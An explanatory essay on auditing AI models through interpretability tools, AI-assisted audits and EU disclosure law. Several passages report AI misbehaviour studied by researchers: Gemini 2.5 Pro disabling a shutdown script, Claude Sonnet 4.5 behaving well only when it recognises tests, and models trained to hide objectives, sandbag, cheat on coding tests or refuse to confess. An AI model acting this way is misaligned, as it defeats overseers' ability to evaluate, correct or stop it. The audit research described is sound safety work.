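Language models are the hardest models to summarise. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for doing so, developed by researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features influenced a single output token (a word or part of a word) and how strongly. The researchers applied the method to a small research model with 18 layers and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

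In each layer of a language model, a mechanism called attention moves information between tokens, and a block of artificial neurons then processes it. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so the researchers train a substitute for these blocks, made of features that more often correspond to one concept. They train it to reproduce the blocks' output while using few features at a time. The largest substitute for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

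The substitute is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add back the difference between its output and the real model's. These corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes," which have no readable meaning. The researchers also fix the attention patterns as they were when the model processed the prompt. The effects of features on one another then simply add up, like points in the loan table:

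strength of an arrow = activity of the first feature × weight between the two features

If a feature has an activity of 3 and its weight to a second feature is 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to the second feature. The sum of all such contributions determines how active the second feature is.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. To shorten it, a program estimates how much each node influences the output through all paths, then keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence. This usually removes about nine in ten nodes, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows may remain.

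Researchers then label the features, mainly by looking at texts that activate them, and group related ones by hand into "supernodes." In one example, they gave the small model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and it completed the acronym with "DAG." The researchers merged three features that responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, because only its first letter mattered here. Their final diagram has paths from "Digital," "Analytics" and "Group" to units that promote the matching initials, and from there to "DAG." To check the diagram, they suppressed individual units in the real model. Suppressing the "Digital" or "Analytics" unit weakened a later unit that promotes "DA," as expected from the diagram.

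### How much of the computation is missing

Without the error corrections, the best substitute for the small model chose the same next token as the model on only half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. The corrections guarantee that the substitute matches the model perfectly on the prompt in question, so this match is no evidence of how much a reader can learn from the graph.

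The researchers instead measure how much of the computation passes through readable features, using two scores defined in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026). Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or the prompt rather than error nodes, weighted by each node's influence. The replacement score is the share of paths from the prompt to the output that run entirely through features. One of Ameisen and colleagues' sample graphs scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, so error nodes supplied a fifth of the input and interrupted about two-fifths of the paths.

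Removing more nodes makes a graph shorter and less complete, as four versions of a graph for another acronym show:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The simplified diagrams that Ameisen and colleagues present to readers are even smaller. They leave out "boring" but necessary parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem. The researchers deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain.

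An average score can also hide a complete failure on an unusual prompt. When a user asked in scrambled capital letters for a program that searches for passwords, the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what caused the refusal. An auditor checking a model's safeguards would particularly want to understand cases like this.

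Fixing the attention patterns hides another part of the computation. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the model correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature that responds to text after "(b)," but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. The labels can also be wrong. Even for simple addition, where the researchers could check what each feature did, they had mislabelled several from example texts alone. They had labelled one feature as detecting any sum ending in 5, when it actually detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

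Later work has filled some of these gaps. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns in terms of features and adds this information to the graphs. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* extends the method to conversations of up to six turns, and its best set of features scored higher on both measures than features learned from single tokens. The interpretability platform Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. But more complete graphs are not necessarily quicker to read, and explanations of attention give the reader more to take in.

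Understanding an attribution graph takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) estimates that annotating one fully takes one to two researcher-hours, and aims to save that time by having a language model do the grouping. Each graph covers one token, so at two hours per graph, a 300-token answer would take 600 hours, or 15 forty-hour weeks. It would be more sensible for an auditor to study a few important tokens, but that would leave out the rest of the answer.

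### Whether readers do better with a summary

There is little direct evidence that people judge a model better from a summary than from the full detail. The closest evidence comes from the apartment experiments, in which people predicted the two-input model's outputs better than the eight-input model's but were no better at correcting its mistakes. However, those experiments compared two different models rather than a long and a short description of the same one. Arora and colleagues found that showing people a simpler imitation of BERT helped them edit reviews but not predict BERT's classifications, and they compared this with giving no explanation rather than a full one.

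Researchers who design summaries often assume that shorter or better-organised summaries help. Koriche and Bounia limit the number of inputs because people can relate only a few variables at once. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar assume that people understand a complicated formula by breaking it into parts. Ameisen and colleagues leave readers to judge whether their groups of features make sense, and Patel and colleagues use a language model to score theirs.

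The assumption is plausible, but a test could support it and still miss the main danger. Suppose, using invented figures, that people apply the lender's summary correctly 95% of the time and the full table, which is harder to use, 85% of the time. People with the summary would predict the model's decision correctly for about 92% of the 1,000 applicants, compared with 85% for people with the full table. But for the 60 applicants affected by the omitted interaction, people with the summary would be right only half the time, while people with the full table might still be right 85% of the time. A useful experiment would have to report results for those 60 separately.

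### Complete or partial understanding

A summary can omit a fault, so an auditor might want to understand the whole model. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks disagree about whether to attempt this.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues explain why their team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They argue that the field's useful results have come from highly incomplete understanding. One example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern of internal activity associated with this recognition. When they subtracted the pattern, the rate of misaligned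 behaviour rose to about 8%, and they did not need to know how the rest of the model worked to do this.

Another of their examples required no access to the model's internals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it could not reconcile the instruction to finish with the instruction to allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

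Nanda and colleagues also object to judging an explanation by how closely it approximates a model. They spent much of 2024 on a technique for extracting readable features and tracked its approximation error, but could not tell what a given amount of error meant in practice. They would rather set researchers a task, such as finding a goal that others have secretly trained into a model. Likewise, a fidelity of 97% does not show whether an auditor could find the doubled penalty. Nanda and colleagues do not rule out that more complete understanding could eventually succeed.

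Leo Gao of OpenAI defends that goal, as a personal view, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Different explanations can fit the same outward behaviour, and Gao argues that understanding a model's mechanism makes it much easier to tell which is right. Programmers can look for a bug by printing a few values, but a debugger often reveals wrong assumptions they didn't know they had made. Gao expects full understanding of a network to help in the same way. For an auditor, the corresponding worry is that a shortened disclosure leaves out the part with the fault, and that nobody thinks to look there.

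Gao points to progress with models that OpenAI trained to have few internal connections. Within a day, researchers can often fully understand the parts of these models responsible for a simple behaviour. These parts contain about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, whereas a 2022 explanation of a similarly complex behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. But OpenAI built these models to be easier to interpret, and randomly chosen parts are much harder to understand than the ones the researchers isolated.

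Specialists can fail to understand even very small networks. *AlgZoo*, published by the Alignment Research Center in 2026, describes networks that find the second-largest number in a list. The researchers believe they more or less fully understand one with 32 weights, but they have not managed this for one with 432. Their standard is demanding because they want to derive a network's accuracy from its weights, without running examples, and to leave no more coincidences unexplained than training had to select for. For a network with ten weights, they derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

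In the network with 432 weights, researchers worked out roughly what five of the 16 internal neurons compute. They also designed a larger network by hand that does the same task with 99% accuracy, but could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in their design. A list of all 432 weights would fit on a page, so a disclosure can be short, complete and accurate and still not let experts fully explain why the model works.

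A commenter on Gao's post doubts that anyone could fully understand a large model, because answering even one question about it with certainty would require showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. The possibility of a fault in the omitted part is also the reason to want complete understanding. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* adds that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for people to grasp.

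How much an auditor needs to understand depends on the question. Partial understanding was enough for Sonnet 4.5 because the researchers knew which property they were looking for. It can also reveal things nobody was looking for, and Nanda and colleagues still value feature-extraction methods for that purpose. But although an auditor can find a fault by understanding only the part of the model that contains it, ruling one out requires understanding the rest as well. An auditor could find every line of the lender's summary fair and still not know about the penalty that kept 30 people from getting a loan.

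## Using AI systems to read a disclosure for the auditor

An AI assistant could read the parts of a disclosure that a summary leaves out, because a language model can work through far more text than a person can. It might find a line such as the lender's doubled penalty. It could describe the disclosure in plain words, point the auditor to suspicious places, or do the audit itself and report its findings. An auditor given only a description still has to decide what to look for. If the assistant does the whole audit, the auditor may never open the disclosure.

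### Describing a model's parts in words

Someone has to group and label the features in an attribution graph before it makes sense to a reader. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates both steps. For each feature, the program calculates how much each word of the prompt contributed to it and how much the feature contributed to each likely next word. The program then groups features with similar patterns. One language model describes each group, and another tries to predict the contributions from the description. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual contributions, so a perfect description would score 1.

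An expert described eight groups from the same graph, which showed how a small open-weight model named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The average scores were:

| Subject of the description | Expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the prompt that activate the group | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| The group's effect on the next word | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The comparison favours the language model because it wrote 20 descriptions of each group and the researchers kept the one that scored best. A language model also scored the descriptions, and a description that helps it predict numbers may not help an auditor.

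Patel and colleagues used a simpler method. They gave GPT-5 mini a short description of each feature and asked it to form the groups, which cost between about 5 and 60 cents per graph. They then compared its groups with those that people had made for 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick out the group's only member from ten features. In the other, it had to pick out the five texts, from a set of ten, that activated the group:

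| Source of the groups | Right feature | Right texts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-5 mini, using the 50 most influential features | 81% | 82% |
| Random grouping | 22% | 55% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

A language model wrote the descriptions for all the groups, including the ones people had made. The scores therefore show that GPT-5 mini's groups were about as coherent as people's, but they don't show whether it describes groups better than people do. Coherent groups can also be uninformative. When Patel and colleagues tried arithmetic questions, the labels were too coarse to show the internal structure that earlier research had found.

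Neither team tested whether people judge a model better after reading the descriptions.

### Translating internal activity into text

Other tools skip the graph and translate a model's internal state directly. An activation is a list of numbers that represents this state at one point in a text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to work as a pair. One copy turns an activation into a few paragraphs of English, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the English alone. Training rewards the pair for getting close to the original numbers:

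share recovered = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the activations)

The pairs they tested reached 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect recovery and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation.

The descriptions helped Anthropic's researchers explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

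The descriptions also contain false details. For example, when the text is about a historical dynasty, a description may name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for repeated themes.

The training method helps explain the errors. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. If a false phrase reliably accompanies a certain activation, the second copy can use the phrase to recover that activation, but a human reader will believe it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore assesses each claim in a description separately. Chen (2026), in *Understanding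 Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that further training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. A different training method limited these details and kept the gain in usefulness.

Another objection is that such a tool may only rephrase the text the model is processing. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The tool's descriptions included the word at 14% to 27% of positions. The tool could not have copied the word from the models' answers, but it may have inferred it from the hints.

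In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested the method on tasks that resemble audits. They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The descriptions apparently brought out knowledge that the model did not report when asked.

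Bazzani and Mossing also reduced false claims by briefly rewarding true claims and penalising false ones at the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They cite research by Karvonen and colleagues in which such descriptions were no better than the plain transcript for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Auditors often need to answer this kind of question, but they can do so directly by making the edit and running the model.

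Anthropic already uses these tools to audit models before release. Lindsey (2026) argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that monitoring a model's internal activity is becoming more urgent because reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

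### Pointing people to suspicious places

An AI assistant can suggest where to look or what the answer might be and leave the verdict to the auditor. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested two kinds of help on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. The participants were lay people, and the AI was GPT-5 mini. The researchers offered help only on the questions where the AI was least confident, and reported results for 122 of them.

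In one condition, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. The suggestions raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The questions the AI got right made up only 38% of the total but accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement (0.377 × 17.4 = 6.6 of 9.9 points).

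On average, then, the suggestions did not make people perform worse when the AI was wrong, whereas written reasons did for lay people judging moles. People tended to stay with the first suggestion and discount a second one, even when the second was right, although seeing a second might have reminded them that the first could be wrong. Suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by narrowing a long text down to one specific idea. They were more likely to mislead people on tedious tasks, where some participants accepted them to avoid the work.

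In the other condition, the AI divided each question into smaller ones and asked people to answer those it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but made no difference on the three sets of questions about deception, though both results come from small numbers of questions. On the deception questions, the AI had divided up the topic of the conversation instead of the task. If a conversation was about gardening, it asked people about the gardening advice, not whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. An assistant that chooses what an auditor looks at can leave out the most important question in the same way.

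The AI was about as confident in its wrong answers about deception as in its right ones, so its confidence didn't help identify which answers needed checking. This is unfortunate because people and the AI made different kinds of errors on some of these questions. People noticed manipulation and patterns familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine work.

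An assistant could also criticise a model's decision instead of suggesting an answer. The counter-explanations in *Adjust for Trust* did this with some success. That experiment concerned single answers, so it doesn't show whether criticism would help people find a fault in a whole model.

A program may also detect signs of a fault that people cannot see. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, trained 100 image models that worked properly and 100 that relied on a misleading cue, such as a stripe added to every picture of one shape. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds using explanations of their outputs, and tested it on models it had not seen. With heat maps for pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time. It did equally well on pictures of other shapes without the stripe,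 where the researchers could see no sign of the fault in the heat maps. With heat maps for pictures of flat shapes, its accuracy was between 72% and 83%.

This suggests that people may miss a fault in an explanation even when the evidence is there. But the researchers judged for themselves what people could see, and did not test it with participants. The classifier also learned from 70 models that all had the same fault. An auditor investigating a new lending model would rarely have such examples, and would have to know about the fault to create them. Even if the classifier flagged the model, the auditor would not know what was wrong with it.

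Patel and colleagues tried an open-ended search instead. Their program annotated 1,000 attribution graphs, and a language model rated how interesting each one was. The researchers reviewed the top ten and found two worth reporting. In one, a small model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork," and features related to rivers were active even though the text had not mentioned water. The model seems to have planned to name a river. The ranking saved the researchers much reading, but they did not check how many of the other 990 graphs were interesting.

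### Letting an AI conduct the audit

People can find a fault in a language model without being told what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in how its trainers graded it, then asked four teams to work out its hidden objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

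One team's failure is weak evidence that access made the difference, but another exercise had a similar result. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that auditors in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) who saw only a model's outputs could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Such exercises are hard to repeat because participants know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 56 models with planted faults. They trained four models to show each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

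The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any of them was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Other ways of prompting, such as making the model continue a raw text | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same, with a second AI writing many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
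| Transcripts from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Tools that read or altered the model's internals raised the success rate, on average, from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. For the other models, the tools made little difference to the success rate or lowered it. The investigator had the most difficulty with models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. It identified their behaviour 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points for these models.

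Some tools produced useful evidence when tested separately but did not help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues found that this was because the investigator often neglected its tools and was distracted by misleading ones. In two-thirds of the runs where it could make the model continue a raw text, it never did. Models altered to be more honest often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

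The investigator also failed to work out what the evidence meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test results. A tool showed active features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Some of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study similarly struggled to interpret the jump in predictions at age 38.

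A more capable investigator might do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as AI systems improve. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI investigators found the cause of the misbehaviour in Marks and colleagues' model more often when they could read descriptions of its activations. The investigators could succeed without seeing the training data that caused the misbehaviour. But real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, because training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave unusually clear traces.

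### Whether an auditor can trust the assistant

The main objection to all three uses is that the auditor has to trust the assistant. If the assistant is a language model, its weights are as hard for the auditor to read as the audited model's. The assistant may also make the same mistakes as that model, and its fluent account may persuade the auditor anyway. Defenders can reply that auditors can check samples of the assistant's work, consult a second assistant or test its claims on the audited model.

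Spot checks work well on a disclosure that people can read. If the assistant reports that the lender doubles the late-payment penalty for people with high debt ratios, the auditor can find that line in the table. Checking for omissions is harder. Suppose 30 of the 990 graphs that Patel and colleagues' program set aside had shown a serious fault. A random sample of 100 would have had only a 4% chance of missing all of them. If only three had, the chance would have been 73%. Spot checks can expose an assistant that often misses faults, but will probably not expose one that misses a rare, important fault.

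A second assistant could catch some of these omissions. If each assistant independently misses 20% of faults, together they will miss only 4%. But assistants built from similar language models may well make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement means little. Auditors could measure this overlap by testing both assistants on models with planted faults, such as those in AuditBench.

A different method is probably a better check than a similar assistant. Besides reading descriptions of activations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues inspected training data, varied prompts and used other interpretability tools. To investigate the unexpected Russian answer, they replaced "vodka" in the prompt with "champagne." The model still answered in Russian, so "vodka" was not the whole cause.

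Experiments are the strongest reply, because their results do not depend on who proposed the claim. To test the claim about the doubled penalty, an auditor could run the lender's model on two applicants who each have one late payment and differ only in their debt ratios, 50% and 51%. If the claim is true, the applicant at 51% should score 12.4 points lower, with 12 of those points due to the extra penalty.

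Claims about a language model's internals are harder to test, but researchers can do it by switching a group of features off or making it more active. Arora, Wu and colleagues did this with a prompt that led a model to give harmful medical advice 28% of the time, such as telling a user in a hurry to take five leftover pills at once. When they switched off a group labelled "pills safety redirect," the rate rose to 88%, as the label would suggest. An auditor who had read only the labels would have expected switching off another group, "unsafe pill advice framing," to make harmful advice less common, but the rate rose from 28% to 56%.

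Experiments do not always give a clear answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to plan the rhyme "rabbit" before writing a line of verse. They edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted it back into numbers and used these to alter the model's activity. The rhyme changed only about half the time, possibly because the plan also existed elsewhere in the model. Some claims have no direct test, such as the claim that a model privately suspects it is being tested. The researchers could only check that descriptions mentioned this suspicion more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often after they made the tests more realistic.

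These replies are much stronger for faults that an assistant reports than for faults it misses, because an auditor can test a reported fault but has nothing to test when the assistant finds none. Suppose half of all models had a hidden fault and an assistant never raised a false alarm. If it found 58% of the faults, as AuditBench's investigator did with its best tool, a model in which it found no fault would have a 30% chance of having one, down from 50%. If it found only 22%, the investigator's average on the hardest models, the chance would be 44%.

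## What a full disclosure is good for when nobody can take it all in

Auditors who cannot understand a whole disclosure, even with an AI assistant, may still do a better audit with it than without it. Most of the experiments tested how well one person working alone could use an explanation in a short time, not whether access to the full details improves an audit. The best evidence on audits comes from an exercise by Marks and colleagues, in which only the teams with the model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, although nobody could have read all the weights. This is weak evidence for disclosure, partly because a complete disclosure does not include training data, but it shows that auditors can succeed without understanding everything they receive.

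### Choosing what to test

An auditor can use a few lines of a disclosure to work out where a model is likely to fail. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested people on an invented apartment that their model overpriced. In the two-input version of the model, a bathroom counts for as much as 350 square feet, far more space than most bathrooms take up. An auditor who compares the two weights can predict that the model will overprice a small home with many bathrooms, and can design a similar test. Participants who saw the weights while pricing apartments were worse at correcting this error, so the weights may be more useful for designing a test than for judging a single case.

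The loan table saves even more work. Without it, an auditor who tested every combination of ten values for each of the four facts would have to run the model 10,000 times, or 100 million times if there were eight facts. An auditor with the table knows that the late-payment rule changes at a debt ratio of 50% and can focus on applicants just above and below that ratio.

People cannot understand a language model's weights by reading them, but software can use the weights to find revealing tests. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes how auditors with access to the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would push a model towards a harmful answer. Auditors who can only send prompts depend much more on trial and error. Those with the weights can also retrain a copy of the model to check for dangerous abilities that it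 does not normally show.

### Dividing and searching the disclosure

A team can divide the reading. A lawyer could look for inputs that lenders are not allowed to use, a credit specialist could judge the penalties, and a statistician could calculate how the penalties affect different groups.

When a team divides up a disclosure, the risk is that nobody examines how one person's part interacts with another's. Suppose five specialists divide a model's 200 inputs equally. Only 3,900 of the 19,900 possible pairs of inputs, about a fifth, fall within one person's share. A complete disclosure lists the interactions the model uses, so the team can assign each one to someone who will study all the inputs involved. Someone also has to check the combined effect of lines of the disclosure that look fair separately.

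With a simple search, software could find every line of a disclosure that uses an applicant's address, or every rule that changes at a certain debt ratio. It could also compare this year's disclosure with last year's and show the auditor only the lines that changed. An auditor would learn little from a list of a language model's changed weights, so these methods work best when the parts of a disclosure have a plain meaning.

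### Proving that a property always holds

Tests only cover the cases somebody tries, but an auditor with the complete rule can sometimes prove that a property holds in every case. In the loan table, for example, a lower debt ratio can never reduce an applicant's score. Each percentage-point drop in the ratio adds 0.4 points to the score, and crossing the 50% line downward can only shrink the late-payment penalty.

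A similar calculation can expose a rule the lender may not have intended. An applicant with a debt ratio above 50% and two late payments loses more than 20 points for debt and 48 for the late payments. To reach 45, this applicant needs more than 63 points from older accounts and accounts in good standing. Accounts averaging ten years would provide only 20, so the applicant would also need 15 accounts in good standing. The auditor can ask the lender whether it meant to be so strict.

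Computers can check much longer proofs. Programmers use computer-checked proofs to show that software can never make certain kinds of error, a method called formal verification. Amazon, for example, has used it on authentication software for its cloud services. The method is hard to learn, which has limited its use, but language models can write the proofs too.

An auditor does not have to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because a proof checker, a small program that other people have verified, rejects invalid proofs (Kleppmann, *Prediction*, 2025). But the auditor still has to choose the right property to prove. For example, the loan table never reduces a score when the debt ratio falls, but it also rewards people who raise their credit limits without repaying anything.

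These proofs concern ordinary code, not trained networks. Programmers can define a memory error exactly, but nobody can define "harmful advice" precisely in terms of a language model's weights. Even exact questions about a network can be hard to answer, as *AlgoZoo* found with a network of only 432 weights.

### Keeping a record for later disputes

A lender may replace its model long before a refused applicant gets to court. If the lender keeps a dated copy of the old model's disclosure and the applicant's data, an expert can recalculate the decision years later, and needs to follow only the steps that affected that applicant.

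The facts behind the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) show why full disclosure can matter. A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting," and the score it sent her suggested very good credit. According to the Vienna court that heard the dispute, the assessment behind the refusal had apparently found the opposite.

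That court appointed an expert, who said CK should receive the data the company had used, the formula, the value it had assigned to each factor, and the ranges of data that got the same value. To let CK check this information, the expert said, the company would also have to list scores calculated under the same rule during the six months before and after CK's. In such a dispute, an expert can use a formula to test the company's account even if the person it affects cannot follow it.

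### What European law asks for

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. A court in Vienna asked the EU's Court of Justice what that phrase meant.

In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Complicated calculations do not excuse a company from this duty. The judges added that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

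The invented lender could easily tell the applicant who scored 26, with a debt ratio of 60% and one late payment, that they would have got the loan without the late payment, or with a debt ratio of 42.5% or lower. This answers a what-if question for the applicant, and participants in Lage and colleagues' experiments found such questions harder than plain predictions. The applicant would also know which facts to dispute if the records are wrong. But the explanation leaves out the doubled penalty, so an auditor looking for unfair rules would still need the table.

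The EU's AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's current text, requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. The accompanying instructions must be concise, complete and comprehensible. They must cover the system's expected accuracy, its known risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups, but the article does not require developers to disclose every weight.

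Article 14 of the Commission's text requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware that they may rely on it too much. The two articles could conflict in practice, because in several experiments extra information about a model's answer made people accept more of its errors.

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products.

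*Article 86*, also in the Commission's text, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a listed high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right, it can cover decisions that a person makes with the system's help. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that its practical effect may be limited.

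The date from which people can use this right is less clear. The Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs' *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025) gave it as 2 August 2026. The later amendment did not change Article 86, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general starting date still stands except where a provision has its own. As worded, Article 86 therefore already applies. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, and the Act will cover most systems already in use by then only if their designs change significantly. Courts may have to decide whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

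The GDPR may change too. *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026) reported in August that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament.

### Objections to disclosure

None of these rules gives everyone a right to see a complete disclosure, and some critics doubt that more disclosure would do much good. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without Knowing*, warn that organisations can release so much information that readers waste time on trivial parts and miss the important ones. For example, a lender could place its late-payment rule among hundreds of lines about date formatting.

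An important rule can be hard to find among the trivial lines of a full disclosure. This is a good reason to include a guide, but a weaker reason to withhold the disclosure from auditors, since that would make the rule even harder to find. Auditors can also use software to remove the trivial lines, although they might remove an important one by mistake.

Ananny and Crawford also argue that transparency can shift responsibility to individuals, who have to find the information, interpret it and decide what matters. The lender could answer a complaint by saying that it had disclosed the doubled penalty and no auditor had objected. Lawmakers can prevent this by keeping the lender responsible for an unfair rule even if no auditor noticed it. Ananny and Crawford point out that exposing a problem may achieve little if the organisation responsible can ignore it, so auditors also need someone with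 the power to act on what they find.

Companies have a different objection, that disclosure can reveal trade secrets. Dun & Bradstreet used this argument against giving CK more information. The Court of Justice ruled that a company making this argument must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also ruled that a country cannot make it a general rule to deny access when trade secrets are involved, as Austrian law did.

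Casper and colleagues suggest ways to protect secrets during an audit. Auditors could work on the developer's premises, or run their analyses through an interface that does not let them copy the weights. Contracts could penalise leaks. These precautions reduce the risk but do not remove it, because an auditor could still remember a valuable idea.

The objection about gaming is harder to answer. Once the lender tells the applicant who scored 26 that a debt ratio of 42.5% would have been low enough, the applicant can ask for a higher credit limit and qualify without repaying anything. The short explanation makes this as easy as the full table would.

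Secrecy would not solve the problem either, since people already improve their credit ratings this way, according to Lipton. The lender could instead count the amount owed, or give more weight to facts that people can improve only by managing their debts better. Secrecy is easier to justify in fraud detection, where a criminal who knows what triggers an alarm can avoid setting it off.

### A short account and full access

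Layered disclosure answers several of these objections by giving most people a short account and letting qualified auditors examine everything. European law already does some of this. People like CK are entitled to a concise explanation, and data protection authorities can demand all the information they need but must keep it confidential. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendment to the AI Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights can also request the documentation they need in "accessible language and machine-readable format." People could then read the same files that software searches.

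A short explanation of a model's decisions must agree with the full disclosure. Dun & Bradstreet's explanation apparently did not match the assessment that led to CK's refusal, and CK could not have discovered why from the explanation alone. Auditors with full access can find such mismatches by checking whether the results expected from the summary match the model's outputs on the same cases.

Layering also requires the public to trust auditors whose evidence it cannot see. That trust would be easier to justify if the developer did not choose the auditors, and if the auditors published their findings and the tests they ran. They would also need access again whenever the model changed, because approval of last year's loan table does not cover a penalty added since.
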